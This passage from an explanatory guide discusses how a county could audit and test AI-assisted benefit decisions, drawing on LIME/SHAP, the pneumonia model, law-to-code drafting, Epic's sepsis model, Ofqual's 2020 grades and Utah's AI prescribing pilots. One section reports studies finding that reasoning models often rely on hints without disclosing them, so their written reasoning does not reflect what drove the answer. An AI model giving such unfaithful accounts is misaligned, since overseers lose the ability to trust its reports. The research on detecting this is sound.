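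These tests show how the model behaves, but only for the changes that somebody thinks of trying. Changing one input at a time can also miss factors that affect the result. Suppose the model marks a claim as suspicious if either the postcode or the phone number points to a certain neighbourhood. If both do, changing either one alone makes no difference, so the auditor may wrongly conclude that the neighbourhood doesn't matter.

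Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, try to explain a single output after the fact. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Ruth's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The formula shows which inputs mattered most in cases like hers. The formula is an approximation, and it can change with the choice of copies and the definition of similarity.

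SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It starts from the model's average output and adds the inputs one by one, in every possible order. Each input is credited with the average of the changes it causes. Say a fraud model gives an average score of 10. With only Ruth's irregular pay the score is 30, with only her recent change of address it is 20, and with both it is 60. Irregular pay adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it gets 30. The change of address adds 10 or 30, so it gets 20. Added to the average of 10, these give her score of 60. But a caseworker who sees "change of address: +20" might think that Ruth would have scored 40 without it, when she would have scored 30. The calculation is correct, but averaging hides the fact that the two inputs together add more points than the sum of what each adds alone. The result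 also depends on what the software substitutes for an input that it treats as missing.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a more general objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the reviewer doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

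An explanation can predict every output correctly and still be wrong about how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. That would not make the tool's effects fair, but someone trying to fix the model would need to know which inputs it uses.

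LIME and SHAP are most useful for suggesting what to test next. If SHAP gives a large value to the change of address, the auditor can alter the address in a few hundred files and see whether the recommendations change.

### When a model writes out its reasoning

A language model can give its reasons in plain English, which looks much more like an explicit rule. It might write that Ruth's average income is $1,900, that the limit is $1,800 and that the county should deny her claim. But perhaps a note from an earlier caseworker calling the claim doubtful led the model to recommend denial. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when the prompt affects the answer directly, in which case the written reasoning may be plausible without having influenced the answer.

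Researchers look for such shortcuts by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether the model follows it without disclosing it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer a hint pointed to. The working and the answer shown to the user diverged in 55.4% of those cases. The rate was 19.6% for one model and 94.7% for another, so a county can't assume a result for one model applies to another. The overall figure is also harder to interpret because some of the models might have given the same wrong answer without a hint.

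Written reasoning can still be useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and other research showing that models may keep producing it long after they have settled on an answer. The explanation of an easy denial may therefore be less reliable than that of a hard one. An auditor can test whether the model relies on its written reasoning by inserting an error and letting the model continue, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* did. If the auditor changes Ruth's average to $1,600 and the model still recommends denial for being over the limit, the calculation probably didn't produce the recommendation.

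Reasoning can also look faithful while leaving out an important factor, as *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier tests. Daniel can still use the text as a set of claims about the file. For example, he can check whether the payslips average $1,900, regardless of how the system produced that claim.

### The pneumonia case

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is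 no better than guessing.

The project also tried a method that learned readable rules from the data. It was less accurate than the network, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a system that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because of hospital care.

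Testing on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed this false lesson. Doctors had treated the asthmatics among them in the same way, so the lesson would have made the predictions more accurate. A researcher could have found it in the neural network by adding or removing asthma in a few patient files, but only after thinking to check asthma.

The researchers assumed that the network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to repair this, but decided not to use the network on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women may also have received more aggressive care, in which case the network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

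Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and trained a more flexible model that people can still read. It has the form

risk score = baseline + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map showing the combined effect of two facts. The model had 56 such graphs. The asthma graph showed the same false pattern as before, and the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious for the same reason. A doctor can delete or redraw a graph without retraining the model.

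*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, explains that the 1990s project missed the pattern for chest pain because its rule learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The project was lucky that its readable rules covered asthma.

The figures don't quite support the claim, sometimes made, that the readable model beat the network. The scores of 0.86 and 0.77 come from a different dataset. On the one that Caruana and colleagues reused, the network had led logistic regression by only about 0.02. Their new comparison on that dataset didn't include a neural network. Logistic regression scored 0.843, the new readable model 0.858, and random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, 0.846. Adding 0.02 to 0.843 gives about 0.863, so the old network may still have been slightly ahead of the new readable model,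 but most of its advantage had gone.

A readable model can also be too large to inspect in full. Caruana and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each patient. It was about as accurate as the best opaque method they tried, but it had more than 4,000 graphs, which is more than any doctor will study.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

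Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. In criminal justice, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

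Rudin also points out that a model can be opaque only because its owner keeps it secret. Companies have a reason for secrecy, since few courts would pay for a model made of three short rules. A county should therefore ask whether a vendor's system is too complicated to understand or only confidential.

However, neural networks for tables have improved since 2018. In 2025, researchers reported in *Nature* that one of them, TabPFN, outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A small gain in average accuracy may not be worth much if the model hides another rule like the asthma one, but the county would have to train both kinds of model on its own claims to find out how large the gain is. If the readable model is about as good, the county has little reason to choose the neural network.

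Rudin's argument is weaker for text and images. No short list of rules can match modern software at reading mammograms. In the Swedish screening trial described earlier, the radiologists couldn't follow how the software produced its risk scores, but the researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women and waited for the cancers that screening had missed to appear. Such evidence can justify relying on an opaque model. The pneumonia researchers didn't have it and would have had to put patients at risk to get it.

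### Formulas, experts and broken legs

Psychologists were comparing simple formulas with experts long before machine learning became common. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and found that the statistical predictions were at least as accurate in nearly all of them. In 1979, Robyn Dawes showed that a formula didn't need carefully chosen weights, and that counting a few relevant factors equally was often enough to beat expert judgement. Experts are good at identifying which factors matter but combine them inconsistently, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

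Meehl also described a case in which a formula fails. It predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are so rare that the formula doesn't include them, but anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction. Ruth's back pay is the same kind of exception for the county, at least until somebody writes a rule for it. However, people tend to see exceptions where there are none. A caseworker who overrides the formula whenever a claim feels unusual will probably do worse than one who never overrides it.

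The county could try to write down what its best caseworkers know, but much of their skill is hard to put into rules. An experienced caseworker may sense that a payslip is odd before she can explain why. If someone asks her for a rule, she will give the main sign and leave out most of the exceptions, because she only thinks of an exception when she sees a case. The signs also depend on each other, so a round figure on a payslip may matter a lot if the employer is a bank but not at all if it is a cleaning company.

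The law sometimes calls for judgement. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines German hospitals that perform fewer than the required number of certain operations. Whether such a hospital may continue depends partly on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about its forecast. The share of hospital sites below the threshold that were still entitled to operate rose from 34% to 64% over the years studied. A rule made of thresholds can't reproduce those decisions, because people had to weigh the doubts each time.

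### Seeing how a model works can make reviewers worse

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a formula works helps people notice when it leaves out an important fact. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used two facts about the flat for some participants and eight for others, but everyone saw the same flats and, in nearly every case, the same predictions.

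Participants who saw the weights of the two-factor formula were better at guessing its predictions, but no more likely to follow it when that would have helped them. In the first experiment, participants with a formula did better on ordinary flats than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. This fits what Meehl and Dawes found.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the formula's prediction was far too high. The reason was visible in the weights, which added $1,050,000 for the three bathrooms. Yet people who saw the weights corrected the prediction less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

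This probably happened because the participants had too much to look at. In the third experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the formula, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the flat was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The clearest result comes from one invented flat, and the participants were members of the public, so trained caseworkers might do better.

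This is consistent with the pneumonia case because the two groups had different tasks. The pneumonia researchers were studying the model itself and had time to ask why asthma would lower a patient's risk. The participants had to judge a series of flats while looking at the model's weights. The county should therefore give its auditor the full income rule, but Daniel may be better off with a short warning that one payslip is much higher than the others.

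### Letting a model draft the rules

A mixed design tries to avoid both the slow work of writing explicit rules by hand and the difficulty of inspecting an opaque model. A language model drafts rules from the regulations, people inspect and test the draft, and ordinary code applies the approved version to each claim. Governments were turning law into code before language models could help. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists programmes in New Zealand and Denmark from 2018, French tax law written in a special programming language, and an Australian state's gaming regulation from 2020.

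The alternative is to have the language model apply the rules itself. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 loan applications against 36 lending rules. It flagged 11 of the 13 known exceptions to policy and others that reviewers had missed, such as missing collateral, but it also wrongly flagged some rules. In one of its two misses, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule as met because the application already mentioned the problem. A mistake like that may or may not happen again on the next application. If the mistake is in code, someone can find the line and correct it for everyone.

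Code also stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas a language model can change while keeping the same name. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right under an invented law on spacecraft. The researchers ran the seven failed scenarios ten more times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. By April, most of these errors had gone, although the model's name was the same. The model had improved, but an organisation that had tested it in March would have been relying on results that no longer described it.

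In the same study, rules in code gave the expected answer in all 225 scenarios. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the code was bound to agree with the rules it contained. Simpson and colleagues, who work for Aethis, which is deploying such a system, acknowledge that the uncertainty moves from the individual decision to how the rules are written. That is still an improvement if somebody checks the rules properly.

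The drafts need checking. Graus gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, the legal text behind 95 sets of rules that the Dutch government uses to tell people whether they need an environmental permit. For the 58 sets that Graus could test, the model's drafts gave the same outcome as the government's versions in only 51–53% of cases on average, even when the model received a list of the correct inputs and outputs. The test counted rare combinations as heavily as common ones, so the error rate for real applicants could be quite different. Half of the sets reached at least 90% agreement in the best of five attempts, but the county wouldn't know which attempt was best without a correct version for comparison.

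Graus also found that a draft can look right and be wrong. The generated rules for reporting wind-turbine noise had nearly the same structure as the official ones but agreed with them in only 30% of cases, so a reviewer who only compared diagrams would have approved a faulty draft. For alarm systems, the model produced two decision steps where the government had nine, but the outcomes matched every time.

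Reviewers can check drafts without a correct version by comparing several of them. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical rules, then used a solver to find cases on which the rules differed. About half of the comparable pairs disagreed on at least one case. One of the nine models then turned some of these cases into short stories that a lawyer could judge. One story concerned police software that sorts people by race from their facial geometry. Four sets of rules prohibited it under the EU's AI Act and four allowed it, and legal commentators disagree about the same clause. The method spares a lawyer from reading every line, but it can't find mistakes that all the drafts share.

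Drafts can also contain the same mistakes that the person checking them makes. Bae used language models to write rules for deciding whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized, and compared the results with those of a rule Bae wrote by hand. When given the right legal provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules that agreed with Bae's in 98.9% of cases, but with the companies' own reports in only 89.0%. Bae's rule agreed with the reports in 89.1%. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the companies' reports, and some arises because Bae's rule leaves out a test of who owns the company. Even so, a county that has the same lawyer interpret the regulations and write the test answers could believe that its system is wrong in 1% of cases when the true figure is several times higher.

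The conversion also loses some of the law's treatment of time. When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, a provision at the end of the decree, outside the main text, let companies keep their old status until March 2018. Adding this provision to the rule, along with a limit on how often a company could use a grace period, raised agreement with the companies' reports for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. An auditor should therefore read the provisions at the end of a law and test dates on both sides of every change in it.

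Converting a legal rule into code also hides doubt about what the rule means. One paragraph of the Korean provision has two plausible readings, and no court or ministry has decided between them. The readings led to different results in 189 cases, and the companies' reports matched the same reading in 130 of those. The code has to use one reading, and nobody can tell from its output that the question was open. Other attempts at conversion had similar problems. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) found that models did best when a legal rule had an explicit trigger, and that narrow exceptions and duties that people breach by failing to act still needed human checks. According to *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), ambiguous wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules, and a compact rule language may not capture conditions that involve time or probability.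 The county could reduce the harm by recording each disputed reading beside the rule and sending the affected claims to a caseworker.

Checking the steps as well as the result helps. *Law And Order* (2026) turns tax forms into code and compares every cell with independently prepared sample returns. When a cell is wrong, the model rewrites only the function that calculates it. A county could likewise compare Ruth's monthly income, three-month average and supplement with independently calculated figures, so that two errors that cancel out don't pass as a correct award.

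A correct rule can still give the wrong result if it is applied to wrong facts. The code for the carer's supplement might need a yes or no on whether the claimant looks after a disabled relative at home, but Ruth answered in a text box. If a language model converts her note to a yes, that step is opaque and the county has to test it separately. If nothing reads the note, the answer may default to no, and the code will apply the rule correctly to a false fact and refuse her the supplement. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models often filled such gaps in legal texts with unstated assumptions, while a formal solver left many cases undecided for lack of information. The county can likewise allow a third answer, "unknown", and have Daniel phone Ruth whenever it comes up.

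## Testing a system before relying on it

The county has to test the system to find out how many real claims contain a note like Ruth's and how often the software misreads one, because reading the rules can't show this. It should first state what the system is for and which errors matter, and then set a pass mark. Next, it should test the system on its own past claims, run it silently alongside existing practice, and pilot it with people checking every case. If those steps go well, the county can loosen supervision in stages. It has to test again whenever the model, the data or the claimants change.

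### What counts as passing

The statement of use might be "recommend approval or denial of housing benefit, based on the current form, to a caseworker who decides". If the county later wants to use the same system to look for fraud, or to send letters that nobody has read, it needs to run new tests.

Vendors may offer results from a related task rather than the one the system will perform. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the start-up Doctronic told regulators its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But Utah was letting the AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions.

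The county then lists the errors separately, because a single accuracy figure would count an overpayment the same as an eviction. It might require that the system wrongly deny fewer than 1% of eligible claimants and miss the supplement for fewer than 2% of carers. It should also require fewer errors than caseworkers make now, so it has to measure their current error rate.

It needs to write all this down before anyone sees results, because it is easy to choose a favorable way of counting afterwards. In Yorke's experiment with questions to the Prime Minister, counting only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed raised the default configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. A vendor who needed 75% could probably find a plausible reason to exclude the disputed questions.

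### How many cases a test needs

If the system makes no errors on 300 old claims, its true error rate may still be above zero. Call the true rate p, and assume that the claims are a random sample of those the system will face. The chance of getting n claims right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 300 claims, the limit is 1%. A system that was wrong on 1% of claims would process 300 without a mistake only about one time in twenty, so the county can reasonably say "below 1%". To say "below 0.1%", it would need 3,000 claims without a mistake.

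The rule applies to each group separately. If carers file 5% of claims, a random sample of 300 claims will include about 15 from carers. Even if the system gets all 15 right, it could be wrong on up to 18% of carers' claims. A random sample would need about 6,000 claims to include 300 from carers. Searching the archive for 300 carers' claims takes less work, provided the old form had a box for carers. If they mentioned being carers only in free text, as Ruth did, someone has to read the files.

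Finding errors raises the limit, and with it the number of cases the county needs:

| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Cases needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 |

The county should choose the number of claims in advance, because extending the test after an error gives a faulty system another chance to pass. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of processing 300 claims without an error. If the county responds to a single error by testing another 175 claims, and accepts the system if it makes no more errors, the system's overall chance of passing rises to about 7.5%. Further extensions raise it again. If the county repairs the fault it found, it also needs fresh claims, because rerunning the old ones shows only that the repair works on them.

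Language models can also produce different outputs from the same input. Yorke ran one unchanged configuration five times, and 5.4% of the questions received more than one label. The county should therefore run each claim several times, although five runs of 300 claims still count as 300 cases, not 1,500.

### Wrong answer keys and rare disasters

The arithmetic works only if the county's old decisions are correct. If 2% of them are wrong, a perfect system will appear to be wrong 2% of the time and will fail a test that allows only 1%. Someone will probably investigate that failure, but nobody will notice the errors that the system shares with the old decisions, such as the missing carer's supplement.

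So the county should have two experienced caseworkers decide each claim independently, without seeing the system's output or the old decision, and have a third settle any differences. They also need to do this for claims on which the system and the archive agree. If they reviewed only the disagreements, they would correct the old decisions that wrongly count against the system but miss the errors it shares with the archive, which make it look more accurate than it is.

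A random sample is of little use when the errors that matter are very rare. To show that a fatal error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, a hospital would need 30,000 cases without one. It can do better by testing the dangerous cases directly. Suppose 1% of the people who use a prescribing app are pregnant, and one of its drugs is unsafe for them. If the app turns away all of 300 test patients who report a pregnancy, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such patients, or fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all users. This works only if somebody has thought of the danger and the test patients resemble real ones.

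Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, can reveal other dangers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to provide a demo for red-teaming. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside red team found possible weaknesses in Doctronic's system if users deliberately abused it, but judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. An organisation can also avoid using a system for decisions where a rare mistake would be grave.

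### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals relied on a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had published a test of it. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the system in 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that 170 customers were using it by the time researchers published what they called its first independent validation.

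*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined how Epic's sepsis model performed on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance and much worse than Epic had reported. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

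Epic disputed the study, partly over how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers granted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The researchers used clinical criteria instead. A hospital that read only Epic's figure wouldn't have known that the two definitions gave such different results.

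Michigan's result could not replace a local test either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external validations. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

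Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. But catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alarm threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. Even at each site's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

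The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching roughly 42% of all cases.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

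### Running silently, then with people

In a silent run, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. The four health systems did this with Epic's old model after they switched their alarms to the new one, which let the researchers compare both versions on the same patients. The county could run its system silently on two months of new claims while Daniel and his colleagues decide them as before.

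Testing a system on new claims can expose faults that don't show up in tests on old files. An archived file may contain a letter that arrived after the decision, for example, so the system has information in the test that it won't have in use. New claims also come with missing pages and blurred photographs of payslips.

Running the test silently matters because people who see a system's output can change the outcomes used to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, patients counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alarm might prompt a clinician to order both. The new model's alarms were live, so they could have helped make its predictions come true. The rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests that this effect was small, but a silent run would have ruled it out.

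A silent run can't show how people will respond to the recommendations, and neither can separate tests of the system and the staff. Suppose the system is wrong on 6% of claims and caseworkers working alone are wrong on 10%. If their mistakes were unrelated and caseworkers checked every recommendation as carefully as they decide claims alone, they might be expected to miss a tenth of the system's errors, leaving 6 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. With the 40% catch rate and 1% wrongful override rate used earlier, there would be 45 wrong decisions per 1,000.

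A supervised pilot tests the person and the system together. The county can randomly assign claims to caseworkers who see the recommendation and caseworkers who don't, then have other people determine the right answers for both groups. If caseworkers without the system are wrong on only 3% of claims and those with it are wrong more often, the system has made decisions worse, even though it is right 94% of the time.

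This question is still partly open in the sepsis research. When the new model was right, it typically raised the alarm 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site, so it could help. But Wong and colleagues measured predictions, not whether patients did better because of them.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, tested a grading algorithm without the teachers whose judgements it would depend on. After the government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, the algorithm ignored the estimates. It took the school's past grades in the subject, adjusted them for the current students' earlier results, and assigned them in order of rank. A brilliant student was therefore unlikely to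 get a top grade in physics if their school had never had one.

Ofqual had tested the grading algorithm on the 2019 results. Teachers hadn't ranked their students that year, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. This in effect gave the algorithm perfect rankings, and many individual grades still came out wrong. Ofqual had no evidence about how well the algorithm would work with teachers' rankings.

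Ofqual and students also cared about different errors. Ofqual wanted to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years, and the algorithm did that. But if a student lost a university place because their grade was too low, it did not help them that another student's grade was too high.

When the A-level results came out in August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Very small classes kept the estimates because they had too few students for the statistics to work, which tended to favour private schools. After protests, the government dropped the algorithm within four days and let students keep their teachers' estimates where those were higher.

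### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is loosening supervision in stages for an app that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported the approval of the app, which Nolla Health launched in the state on October 5, 2026. The app scores photographs of the patient's face, takes a medical history and chooses from a short list of creams and gels.

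In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until about the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, they check only a sample. Accounts of the sampling differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly checks, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions.

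If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 3%. If the first 500 contain none, the rule would put it below about 0.6%, which still allows 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients. That error rate may be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be poor for a blood thinner.

However, 100 agreements in a row would be unlikely. Nolla says clinicians agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, and at exactly 96%, the chance of such a run is under 2%. The actual pass mark is lower. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians to advance, and the AI must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient it should have sent to a physician.

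With 100 patients, 95% agreement is weak evidence, because the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. A system that physicians would disagree with 10% of the time has a 6% chance of passing, and one they would disagree with 4% of the time has a 21% chance of failing. The hard-stop condition is stricter but is tested on fewer cases. If only five of the first 100 patients need a hard stop and the AI catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such cases. If it caught all 25 such patients among 500, it could still be missing up to 11%.

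Agreement also depends on how carefully the physicians check the prescriptions. If they noticed only 40% of wrong prescriptions, a clean record would support an upper limit on the error rate of 7.5% after 100 patients and 1.5% after 500. Two physicians review each prescription in the first stage, which should help if they work independently. Physicians can also agree with a treatment that doesn't work. Patients have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours. The check-ins and adverse event reports may be a better guide to patients' health than the agreement rate.

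A total of 500 clean cases would also provide little evidence about each drug. The pilot covers eight drugs, so an even split would give about 62 patients per drug and an upper limit of 5% on each drug's error rate. Doctronic's pilot is better designed in this respect, because physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. If they found no errors, the upper limit would be 1.2% for each class.

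Once physicians check only a sample of prescriptions, small faults become hard to see. If a fault affects five patients in a month and physicians check a random 10% of prescriptions, they have a 59% chance of missing all five. The state could keep full review in place longer for the riskier cases and require only sampling for the rest.

Utah at least makes each step depend on results. Nolla needs the state's approval to advance, and Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage about three months after launch. By then, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state is also setting up a network of independent evaluators, so companies won't be the only ones judging their own products.

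### When to test again

A passing test result applies only to the system the organisation tested. As the spacecraft-law experiment showed, a language model can change while its name stays the same, so the county's contract should require the vendor to announce updates. Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any amendment to the proposal, which includes the safety protocol. A county could add that every model update counts as an amendment.

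The model can also stay the same while the conditions it is used in change. A new form might ask for weekly pay instead of monthly pay, or hundreds of people with redundancy payments might apply for benefits after a factory closes. A hospital that opens a cancer ward has reason to retest its sepsis alarm because its mix of patients will change.

The county can keep a set of test claims that the vendor never sees and add recent claims to it for each retest. It should retest the caseworkers along with the system. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in 2026, recommends reassessing human oversight after every update, because a change in the system's logic can make the reviewers' training obsolete. If caseworkers have learned to watch for errors in back pay, and the new version handles back pay correctly but mishandles tips, they will be checking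 for the wrong errors.

### Who has to produce the evidence

An organisation may skip much of this testing because a person will check the output anyway. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules on human oversight encourage this. The 41 policies Green surveyed relied on people to do things that most research suggests people can't do reliably. The policies then make flawed tools look legitimate. An agency can answer complaints about a tool's mistakes by saying that a caseworker has the final say, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker when a mistake gets through.

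Green would require the agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to show that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it had approval. If a tool was untrustworthy or violated fundamental rights, adding a human reviewer wouldn't make it acceptable.

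The argument is consistent with human oversight working in some settings. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists and software worked well together, and the hospital knew this because researchers had tested the combination. Green wants agencies to have roughly this kind of evidence.

EDPS takes a similar position in its 2026 checklist. It says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until someone has fixed the underlying problems. This guards against misreading the cost formula, which can favour review even when the system itself is not worth using. At an error rate of 10%, review was well worthwhile, but with the same caseworkers about 7% of decisions would still be wrong afterwards. "Frequent" needs some interpretation, though. Sending a tenth of a screening programme's scans to a second radiologist is a planned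 division of labour, which is different from having staff correct a faulty system all day.

Delay has risks too, because the existing decisions also contain errors. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. For sepsis, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to 4% higher mortality, so patients may die while a hospital tests an alarm that works. In Utah, the average wait for a dermatologist is 61 days and 11 counties have no dermatologist, according to company figures in KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*.

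This is a good reason to compare a system with existing practice rather than with perfection, but a weaker reason to skip the comparison, because without a test the county doesn't know whether the system would reduce errors or add to them. If caseworkers alone are wrong on 10% of 8,000 claims a month, and the system would lower this to 4.5%, each month of delay causes 440 avoidable errors. But if the system would raise it to 15%, each month of use causes 400 extra errors until somebody stops it, which took years in the case of Robodebt.

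The test can also be fairly quick. If carers file 5% of the county's 8,000 monthly claims, a silent run will collect 300 of their claims in about three weeks.

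## Finding what a recommendation leaves out

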